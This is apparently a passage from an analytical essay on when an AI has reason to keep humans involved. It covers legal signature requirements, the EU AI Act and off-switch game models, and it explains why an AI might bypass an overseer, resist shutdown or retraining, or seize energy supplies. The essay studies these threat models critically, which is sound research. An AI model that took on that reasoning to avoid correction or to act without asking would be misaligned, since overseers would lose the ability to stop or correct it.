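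Only one state has to allow such a company, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because software is hard to catch and impossible to imprison. He also doubts that any government could keep software from controlling companies, because states compete for incorporation fees, companies can move easily, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

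### Delaware's AI company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, may soon officially recognize companies managed by AI agents. A draft bill of June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create this type of company, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that businesses run by AI will move offshore, out of reach of the courts, unless the United States gives them a legal form that holds them accountable. Both have a stake in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits the companies and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project.

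Even an AIC would need exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware company, and would dissolve without one. An AIC can't be a member of another AIC, which rules out Bayern's loop of two companies owning each other. The member signs the company's official filings under penalty of perjury. Only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the AIC as suing at the agent's direction.

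The member would have far more power than Bayern's 1,000 strangers. Under the draft, the member can read any record the company keeps, change the AI's abilities and training, and dissolve the company at will. The liability rules give the member mixed incentives to use these powers. A member who allows the company to act outside its stated purpose is liable if they "knew or should have known", so ignorance is a poor defence. But a person who signs an inaccurate filing owes damages only if they knew it was wrong, which weakens the incentive to check it.

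The member also has limited liability, provided the company holds enough capital. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner could therefore divide one business among many small companies. If 100 companies hold $10,000 each, a customer who suffers $200,000 of damage from one of them can recover only $10,000, though the group holds $1 million. Zucca adds that many such companies may run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once.

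Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review from late November, reports that the bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Critics cited in the review call the AIC a solution in search of a problem. They argue that fear of losing their jobs, reputations or freedom restrains people in business, and that a company without people lacks this restraint. If the bill passes, the state will test AICs for 30 months before deciding whether to make them permanent.

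### Someone to take the blame

A person can also serve an AI in a less obvious way, by being responsible when something goes wrong. In one of Bhatt's examples, OpenAI's shopping agent Operator chooses the goods but hands control at the checkout to the user, who pays and bears the consequences of the purchase. Similarly, a hiring agent may rank candidates and ask a manager to approve its top choice, leaving the manager to face any discrimination claim. Bhatt calls this "a transfer of risk dressed as collaboration" and says that agents collect confirmations to protect their developers.

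He gives no evidence about developers' motives, and the pause at checkout has a more innocent explanation. The money belongs to the user, who may well want a chance to say no before it leaves the account. But even a well-meant pause can give the developer less reason to care whether the user's review works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopping agent places 10,000 orders a year and 1% go wrong at a cost of $200 each, or $20,000 in total. Suppose also that careful reading of the orders would catch half the mistakes. If a click moves the whole loss to the user, the developer gains nothing from that reading except a happier customer. If the developer keeps the liability, as Bhatt proposes, the reading would save the developer $10,000 a year, or $1 per order. That would pay for two minutes of somebody's time at $30 an hour, and it gives the developer a reason to display the information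 the reader needs.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term for how a human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the technology did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the indicator on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and made the accident worse. They received much of the blame, although the indicator was misleading. Sterz and colleagues would say that the operators lacked epistemic access, one of the conditions they set for moral responsibility. A person can therefore be very useful as someone to blame without meeting the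 conditions for deserving blame.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to give the person some means of control. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 would not cover Mona, the AI that runs the café in Stockholm, for ordering milk, but probably would if Mona chose between job applicants.

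Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

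For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

On paper, Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. But it sets no minimum time for a review, so an overseer who can reverse a decision may have little time to consider it if 200 more are waiting. It also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which is easier to check than whether they actually do.

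These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

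### Can a rule for human oversight do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. They typically let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person has the final say. But research suggests that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad advice from the algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases.

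If that is right, the condition gives little protection, but it still makes the algorithm easier to defend. An agency can answer every complaint about errors or bias by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The policy then makes it easier to adopt a faulty system, and the official takes the blame for its mistakes. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both.

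There is still a good case for oversight rules. Without them, an organisation might provide no way to stop a system, and a stop button that operators use once in five years may be worth having even if most of their daily checks are superficial. A rule also gives people outside the organisation something to enforce. If the law entitles a patient to a doctor's decision, she can complain that no doctor really made one. Green's evidence counts against assuming that a person will catch the errors, but his proposal allows human oversight where someone has shown that it works. A rule seems most likely to do harm when it treats a person's presence as sufficient.

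### Health insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

A required review can involve very little. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations not on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs. A company doctor then signed off on the denials, often in batches and without opening the patient's file.

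Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures and that most claims it processed were paid automatically. It also said that nobody was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were denied could still be billed, however. Cigna added that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not artificial intelligence. The use of a fixed list to select claims limits what the case can show about self-directed AI, but the doctors' role would have been much the same if a more capable system had produced the list of denials.

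A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, and patients in California sued the company in July. In 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. California also passed a law, in force since January 2025, under which only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may issue denials based on medical necessity. This person must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so a signature alone does not meet the requirement.

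### How long the law will require a person

As robots improve, people become less valuable for physical work. A legal requirement for a human signature doesn't weaken this way, because an AI's signature gains no legal force when the AI gets better at its job. So in the retention condition, b stays high for people in general, though not for any one signer.

This reason to keep a person could therefore outlast every advance in AI ability, but a legislature can remove it quickly, and better AI makes that more tempting. Delaware earns about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, according to Spotlight Delaware, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described the income from a new type of company as a huge benefit. If one state drops the requirement that a company have a member, companies elsewhere can register there.

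An AI may also be able to avoid the requirement without any change in the law. Bayern noted in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that digital currency lets software hold and spend money without a bank. He has since added that somebody could register a company under a false member's name. An AI that used either method might struggle to rent a shop or get credit from a careful wholesaler, but it could still buy computing power from a seller who doesn't check who the buyer is.

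Whether a signature is enough depends on what the law requires of the signer. A contract generally binds someone who signs it without reading it, so for a contract the AI needs only a signature. California's rule for insurers is stricter because it requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, which a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly do. Personal liability can also make signers more careful, if they can understand what they are signing and can refuse. The member of a Delaware AIC would have the records and the power to close the company, and might read the records before signing a filing under penalty of perjury. A shopper at a checkout can refuse to pay but may not know which cheaper or safer products the agent passed over.

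## Information: when an AI gains by asking a person

An AI may need people for what they know as well as for their signatures. If it is trying to do what someone wants but isn't sure what that is, the person's objections are useful evidence. It could therefore have a reason to let the person switch it off, since that is also an objection.

An AI will usually have something to ask about, because instructions are rarely complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective with a contract. Two people might agree on the sale of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. They probably don't mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but nobody writes down every such case. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and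 the program learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race, though anyone watching could have said this wasn't what OpenAI intended.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a small mathematical model of an AI that can ask first. A robot has a plan that is worth some amount U to a human. U is positive if the plan would do her good and negative if it would do her harm. The robot wants U to be high but doesn't know what it is, while the human does. The robot can do one of three things:

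- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human;
- announce the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The model belongs to a wider approach to AI safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the premises of that approach: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from what people do.

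Suppose the human allows the plan whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative. If the robot waits, the result is U for a good plan and 0 for a bad one. Its average is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability. If the robot decides alone, it can get the average value of the plan or 0, whichever is higher. The gain from asking is the difference:

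**gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

The gain from asking can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as high as both U and 0, so its average is at least as high as that of either alternative. If the robot thinks the plan could turn out good or bad, the gain is above zero. For a plan that looks good on average, the gain equals the chance that the plan is bad multiplied by the average harm it would then do, because the human's veto prevents that harm.

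Stuart Russell, one of the model's creators, illustrates it with a hotel booking, an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking without asking.

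The robot gains only if the human is more likely to stop bad plans than good ones. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would stop good plans as often as bad ones, so the robot would do better to protect itself from lightning. The same goes for a human who presses the switch at random.

### How the gain shrinks

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 1. The standard deviation, σ, measures how unsure the robot is. For this distribution, the formula becomes

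**gain = Φ(1/σ) + σφ(1/σ) − 1**

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. At σ = 2, this gives 0.6915 + 0.7041 − 1, or about 0.396.

The original model has no penalty for asking, but a question takes up the person's time and delays the work. The last column of the table includes a penalty of 0.05 for asking.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the plan is bad | Gain from asking | Gain after a cost of 0.05 |
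|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.046 |

The AI should stop asking when the standard deviation σ falls to about 0.85. Only the AI's confidence changes from row to row; the plan's average value and the human's knowledge stay the same. At σ = 0.5, about one plan in 44 would still harm her, and the AI would carry it out without asking.

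In the retention condition, the gain from asking is part of b and the loss from asking is part of c. As the AI learns, it gains less by asking, so a person kept for information becomes less valuable, unlike one kept to provide a signature.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI permanently unsure of itself. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, however, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Making it less sure than that lowers the value it produces, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that had seen Alice enjoy the same hotel ten times, and still had no idea whether she liked it, would be little help to her because it would keep asking questions it should be able to answer itself.

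### People who give the wrong answer

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do, and a toddler pressing the switch gives almost no information about whether the car is driving badly.

The simplest way to add mistakes to the model is to suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad. Let G be the plan's average benefit, counting bad outcomes as zero, and H its average harm, counting good outcomes as zero. Acting alone is worth G − H. Waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εH, because a wrong answer either blocks a good plan or lets a bad one through. Waiting is better only when

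**ε < H / (G + H)**

For the three rows of the table, the limits are 22%, 7% and 0.4%, even if asking takes no time or effort. So at a standard deviation of 0.5, the AI would do better to bypass even an overseer who is right 99% of the time.

A fixed error rate is harsh, since people are usually more careful when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a human who errs mainly on decisions that hardly matter. For a normal distribution with mean μ, they show that the gain is

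**σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of an override)**

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow a plan when the plan gets slightly better. For the toddler, it is close to zero. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if overrides were unrelated to the plan's merits. Whether the AI gains by asking depends on how unsure it is, compared with how unreliable it thinks the person is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version, proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

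Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But her answer could mislead Rob if it mishears her, if she lies, or if she doesn't know what she wants. Once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%, booking without asking is better. Neth adds that if Rob is more confident to begin with, even rarer errors are enough to make asking the worse choice.

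At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice first would not change Rob's decision, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. If she said "no", there would still be a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and an 84% chance that she would dislike it, with an average value of −5. Booking would still have a higher expected value than not booking, by about 2.8. Neth concludes that wanting information is different from deferring. Rob has a reason not to ask for an answer that would bind him. If the answer isn't binding, he can ask and then ignore it, which leaves Alice with what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

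Rob's reasoning is sound if its first impression of Alice was sound. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences correctly in advance, since the AI would defer while it learned them. Neth points out that designers must instead get the AI's starting beliefs right, which is probably just as hard. Russell has imagined an AI whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. If that AI had confident enough starting beliefs and slight doubts about people's answers, it might go ahead without asking. Neth accepts that an AI might defer in most cases, but argues that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading answers are too common to dismiss.

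Neth also doubts the claim that an AI would always want information. That claim rests on a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. According to the theorem, free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, provided that they maximise expected value and are certain to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. But an AI built to give extra weight to the worst case can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. In complicated cases, no computer can revise its beliefs exactly by those rules, and an AI that knows its revisions may go wrong can sometimes have reason to refuse free information. These objections apply to particular designs. Misleading answers seem the more serious problem because they arise even for an AI that reasons perfectly.

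### Is disobedience a feature or a bug?

It would be odd to want an AI that obeys every mistaken order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) point out that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They study a robot that receives an order at each step, infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, and decides whether to obey.

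A robot that reasons as well as possible from a correct model of the person provably does at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. In the paper's simulations, with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were the best choice. The robot gains more in the long run from disobeying an erratic person, but such a person is also harder to learn from, so the advantage takes longer to appear.

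All of this assumes a correct model, but Milli and colleagues also tested robots with faulty ones. A robot whose model left out something the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, while a robot that tracked extra, irrelevant things was more obedient. Suppose the AI in the shop models customers' tastes and budgets but not their allergies. When the employee refuses to stock a cheap and delicious nut biscuit, the refusal looks like a mistake to the AI. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a warning sign for robots that estimate preferences in one simple way. Such a robot should nearly always follow the first order it gets, so one that would disobey that order is probably missing something.

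*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a small error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game.) In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

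The faulty AI is still unsure about the person's preferences, as the theory requires, but both values it considers possible are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. In 5% of all cases, the error coincides with the harmful outcome, causing a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the game's maximum payoff. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the AI expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from carrying on.

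In Carey's example, a stop that works without the AI's agreement does help. If the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop the AI if it does anything else. She then gets 0.9 on average. But if the AI can avoid the stage where the command works, the faulty version will do so, and the loss returns. Carey would rather have safety depend on one small, carefully verified piece of software than on all of the AI's beliefs being correct.

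*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents the disagreement as one about whether disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey does. It can be both, because an AI with a good model disobeys when the person is wrong, while one with a bad model may disobey because it mistakenly thinks she is. Someone who sees only the disobedience can't tell which has happened.

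### What the person doesn't know

An AI may also have reason to bypass a person who never makes mistakes, if she can't see what it sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants an AI to run code that deletes some files. Her computer has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and she knows which. The code suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The result is 0 if the code doesn't run, and the results if it does are as follows.

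| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for permission. With version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she says no. With version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she says yes. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Even though the AI fully shares her goal and she reasons perfectly, both do better when it acts without asking her half the time.

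If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. The average would also be 2 if she told the AI her version number and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove the general result that if either party can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make all the decisions. So when communication is good, little is lost by keeping the human in control, but the same is true of letting the AI decide alone.

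More information or communication never lowers the best result a human and an AI can achieve together. In some cases, though, giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often when both play as well as possible. Letting them communicate through a limited channel can also reduce how often it defers. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this kind will accept shutdown under four conditions. Two of them, which few workplaces could guarantee, are that the AI knows everything the human has observed and that the human never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better.

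Lack of information therefore harms oversight. It makes a person a poor judge of the AI's plans, and it can give even a well-meaning AI a reason not to consult her, as in the file example.

### When there is nothing left to ask

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the plan's value only by seeing whether the human presses the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. A robot with other sources, such as the human's old hotel reviews, might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill the gaps in their instructions from law and culture, much as courts fill the gaps in contracts. An AI that did this well would have less need to ask any particular person.

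Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, defeats the whole approach. An AI has "fully updated" when it has revised its beliefs using all the evidence it can get. *updated deference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument.

Suppose an AI has three equally likely theories about the right goal and believes that people know which is correct. A result that is excellent by one theory is worthless by the others. The AI begins work on one theory, and its programmers rush to the off switch, which rules out that theory and leaves two. To use invented numbers, suppose that fully achieving the right goal is worth 100 and that people working without the AI would achieve 60. The AI can expect only 50 if it guesses between the remaining theories, so it does better to let people switch it off,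 even though they are much less capable.

But the AI could instead avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows which theory is right, and then achieve, say, 95, which is better than 60. So an AI that expects to know the answer next month has a reason to resist shutdown today.

If the AI learns the right goal, people might be glad that it carried on. But it could learn everything its design allows and still be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but like Carey's faulty AI, it has no doubts about the part of its goal that is wrong. Once it finds out that people like red, it has nothing left to ask them, and it makes red paperclips over their objections.

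Designers could try to keep the AI unsure by making it believe that it can't learn the right goal from watching people, but this would also remove its reason to accept being switched off. The AI was willing to be switched off only because it expected people to pursue the right goal afterwards. If their behaviour has so little to do with that goal that the AI can't learn from it, the AI has no reason to expect them to pursue it. An AI with doubts that no evidence could settle would average over the possible goals and act on the result.

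In an exchange recorded in the blog post, Russell replied that staying switched on and observing is itself a plan, and that the human might object to it, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that its plan is harmless, it still gains by asking. He also thinks the paperclip example assumes what it sets out to prove, because an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero from the start. If its final idea of human preferences was only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

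Yudkowsky replied that the AI can stop asking before it is certain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, as the AI in the table does at a standard deviation of 0.5. He believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, the AI would be safe to leave running, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off. If the programmers had left out a line of code, they wouldn't be able to add it later.

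The post leaves open its central question, which is whether an AI could end up with a wrong idea of human preferences that nobody can correct. Carey's example shows that an ordinary programming mistake is enough to cause this in a simple model, but not how likely it is in a real system. Russell's answer seems right for an AI that starts with a wide enough range of possibilities, and it is easier to include the truth somewhere in a range than to state it exactly. But no computer can reason about every possible set of values, as Carey notes, so designers would have to use approximations, any of which might leave out the truth.

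*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an AI that cared about human preferences would treat people's attempt to stop it as a credible signal and change its beliefs about what would happen if it carried on. AI systems may not always do what people want, but it is a much stronger claim that one would be so indifferent that it caused a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes such indifference without argument. It works less well against the paperclip example, because that AI does listen to people, but only about colour.

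### Accepting correction for its own sake

If deference based on uncertainty runs out, designers could try to make an AI accept correction whether or not it has anything to learn. In 2015, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues called such a system corrigible. By their definition, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes, a corrigible AI "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the usual incentives to resist. Carey lists their requirements:

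- It has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself.
- If it builds other AI systems, they obey shutdown commands too.

The robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because the human's decision suggests that its plan is bad. A corrigible AI would accept shutdown even if it remained quite sure that its plan was good, and even if the gain from asking had fallen to 0.004 or below zero.

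This is hard to build into a system that maximises a score. If shutdown scores too low, the AI avoids it, and if it scores too high, the AI presses its own shutdown button. Designers can try to make the AI exactly indifferent by giving it the same score for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. According to Carey, this indifference is fragile, because the AI would dismantle the button if it could use the parts or computing power to raise its score even slightly. Another approach is to build an AI that acts as if nobody would ever switch it off, so it has no reason to guard against shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that some common learning methods already behave this way.

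*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), which builds on work Max Harms published in 2024, proposes that an AI's only fundamental goal should be to help a designated person, the principal, understand, guide and correct it. The AI would protect itself only because the principal might need it as a tool, so an order to shut down would always take priority. If the principal told it to maximise a company's profits, it would ask over what period and by what methods, and make sure she could change or cancel the instruction later.

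Their examples show how such an AI would differ from a merely helpful one. It finds a refrigerator door open and closes it, because the principal can warm the food up later but can't reverse spoilage. Then it tells her, in case she had left the door open for a reason. If she tells it to throw away everything in the pantry, it does. An AI that gave the unexpired cans to a food bank instead would fail the test, because it would be pursuing a goal other than keeping her in control.

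In one example, an AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and by the same standard Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. A purely corrigible AI is only as decent as its principal. They suggest certifying principals, auditing them and holding them legally responsible, along with technical limits that would block certain harmful acts whatever the principal wanted. Those limits may well be sensible, but the principal can't correct them.

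Potham and Harms hope that corrigibility would reinforce itself, because a nearly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with a related argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly produce a stable tendency to accept correction. However, this tendency might not carry over to situations unlike those in training. Potham and Harms propose testing the idea on models of different sizes, including whether the models comply with shutdown and ask for guidance when an instruction is ambiguous. They report no results, so this kind of corrigibility is still a proposal.

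If somebody did build such an AI, correction would be part of its goal, so b in the retention condition would stay high even after the AI had learned everything the principal knew. The AI would also have a reason to keep her well informed. Rob needs only a reliable yes or no about a hotel, so it has to tell Alice the price and location but not how it chose the hotel or what else it plans to do with her money. A corrigible Rob would explain all of this without being asked, because Alice can't correct what she doesn't know about.

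## Trade, affection and the reasons to discard a helper

A self-directed AI might gain by hiring people even if it could do every job better than any person, needed nobody's signature and had nothing left to ask them. Economists call the reason comparative advantage.

A party has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up less by doing the task than the other party would. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a master weaver and an apprentice. The master winds bobbins faster, but every hour of winding is an hour away from the loom, where the apprentice would be a poor replacement, so the apprentice winds the bobbins. David Ricardo worked out the principle in 1817, and economists mostly use it to explain trade between countries.

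### Worse at everything and still worth hiring

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or carry out 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can write one report or carry out half an inspection. The AI is faster at both jobs. But for each inspection it carries out, the AI gives up 10 reports it could have written, while the person gives up only two.

If the AI does its four daily inspections itself, they take 24 minutes of an eight-hour day and leave time for 760 reports. If the person does them, they take her whole day, and the AI writes 800 reports. Her work is therefore worth 40 reports a day to the AI, or five an hour. Working alone, she could write eight reports a day, or one an hour. If the AI pays her 24 reports a day, or something of the same value, it keeps 776, and she gets three times what she could have written herself. Any wage between one and five reports an hour leaves both of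 them better off.

She also needs food, heat and housing. If her help gains the AI five reports an hour, but providing for her uses resources that could have produced six, the AI loses one report for every hour it keeps her. In the retention condition, b is 5 and c is 6. Comparative advantage means she can earn more by trading with the AI than by working alone, but she may still not earn enough to live on.

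Her value doesn't necessarily fall as the AI improves. The table assumes her upkeep takes 2% of the AI's electricity, which the AI could otherwise use to write reports.

| What the AI can do in an hour | Value of the person's hour | Cost of her upkeep | Gain from keeping her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reports or 10 inspections | 5 reports | 2 reports | 3 |
| 1,000 reports or 10 inspections | 50 reports | 20 reports | 30 |
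| 1,000 reports or 100 inspections | 5 reports | 20 reports | −15 |
| 100 reports or 100 inspections | 0.5 reports | 2 reports | −1.5 |

When the AI gets better only at reports, she becomes more valuable, because each hour it spends on inspections now means more reports left unwritten. When it gets ten times better at both jobs, her hour is still worth five reports, but the electricity she uses could now produce 20.

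In this example, the helper is worth keeping as long as she uses less electricity than the AI would need for the same inspections, which is true until the AI can do 25 an hour. The AI's speed at writing reports makes no difference. If her upkeep used only things the AI had no other use for, she would be worth keeping in every row.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, draw the same distinction. An AI can copy itself, so it won't run short of time as a weaver does. It is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could hire them for any work that would otherwise tie up its processors. In their example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers gets people to look after its servers in exchange for something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. If the AI is short of energy instead,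 people compete with it for the thing it needs most. Salib and Goldstein expect such an AI to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They suggest that a very capable AI might escape an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. That could happen, but the shortage could also get worse, because an AI that is short of chips has a reason to build more chip factories, which need electricity and land.

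The economist Noah Smith is more confident that people will keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. A reply to him, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the theory of comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations far from the one it was made for. The simplest version of the theory leaves out the cost of keeping a worker alive, which decides the example above.

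### A game of conflict and trade

Salib and Goldstein think trade could also keep the peace between people and AI. They start from a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

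Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are invented, but Salib and Goldstein think current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property, creates similar incentives. If an AI's goals overlap with its developer's by 40%, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the AI has reason to resist.

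A legal ban on deleting AI systems would be a fragile solution. With the payoffs in the table, people could get 5,000 by exploiting an obedient AI. If they gave up 1,500 of that to treat it less badly, they would still have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, and the AI would get 1,500 by obeying but only 1,000 by fighting. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no concession would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and that would leave people with less than 3,000. People could also repeal the ban once they felt safer.

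Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The two sides could then make many small contracts, such as exchanging computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach no court would be left to enforce it.

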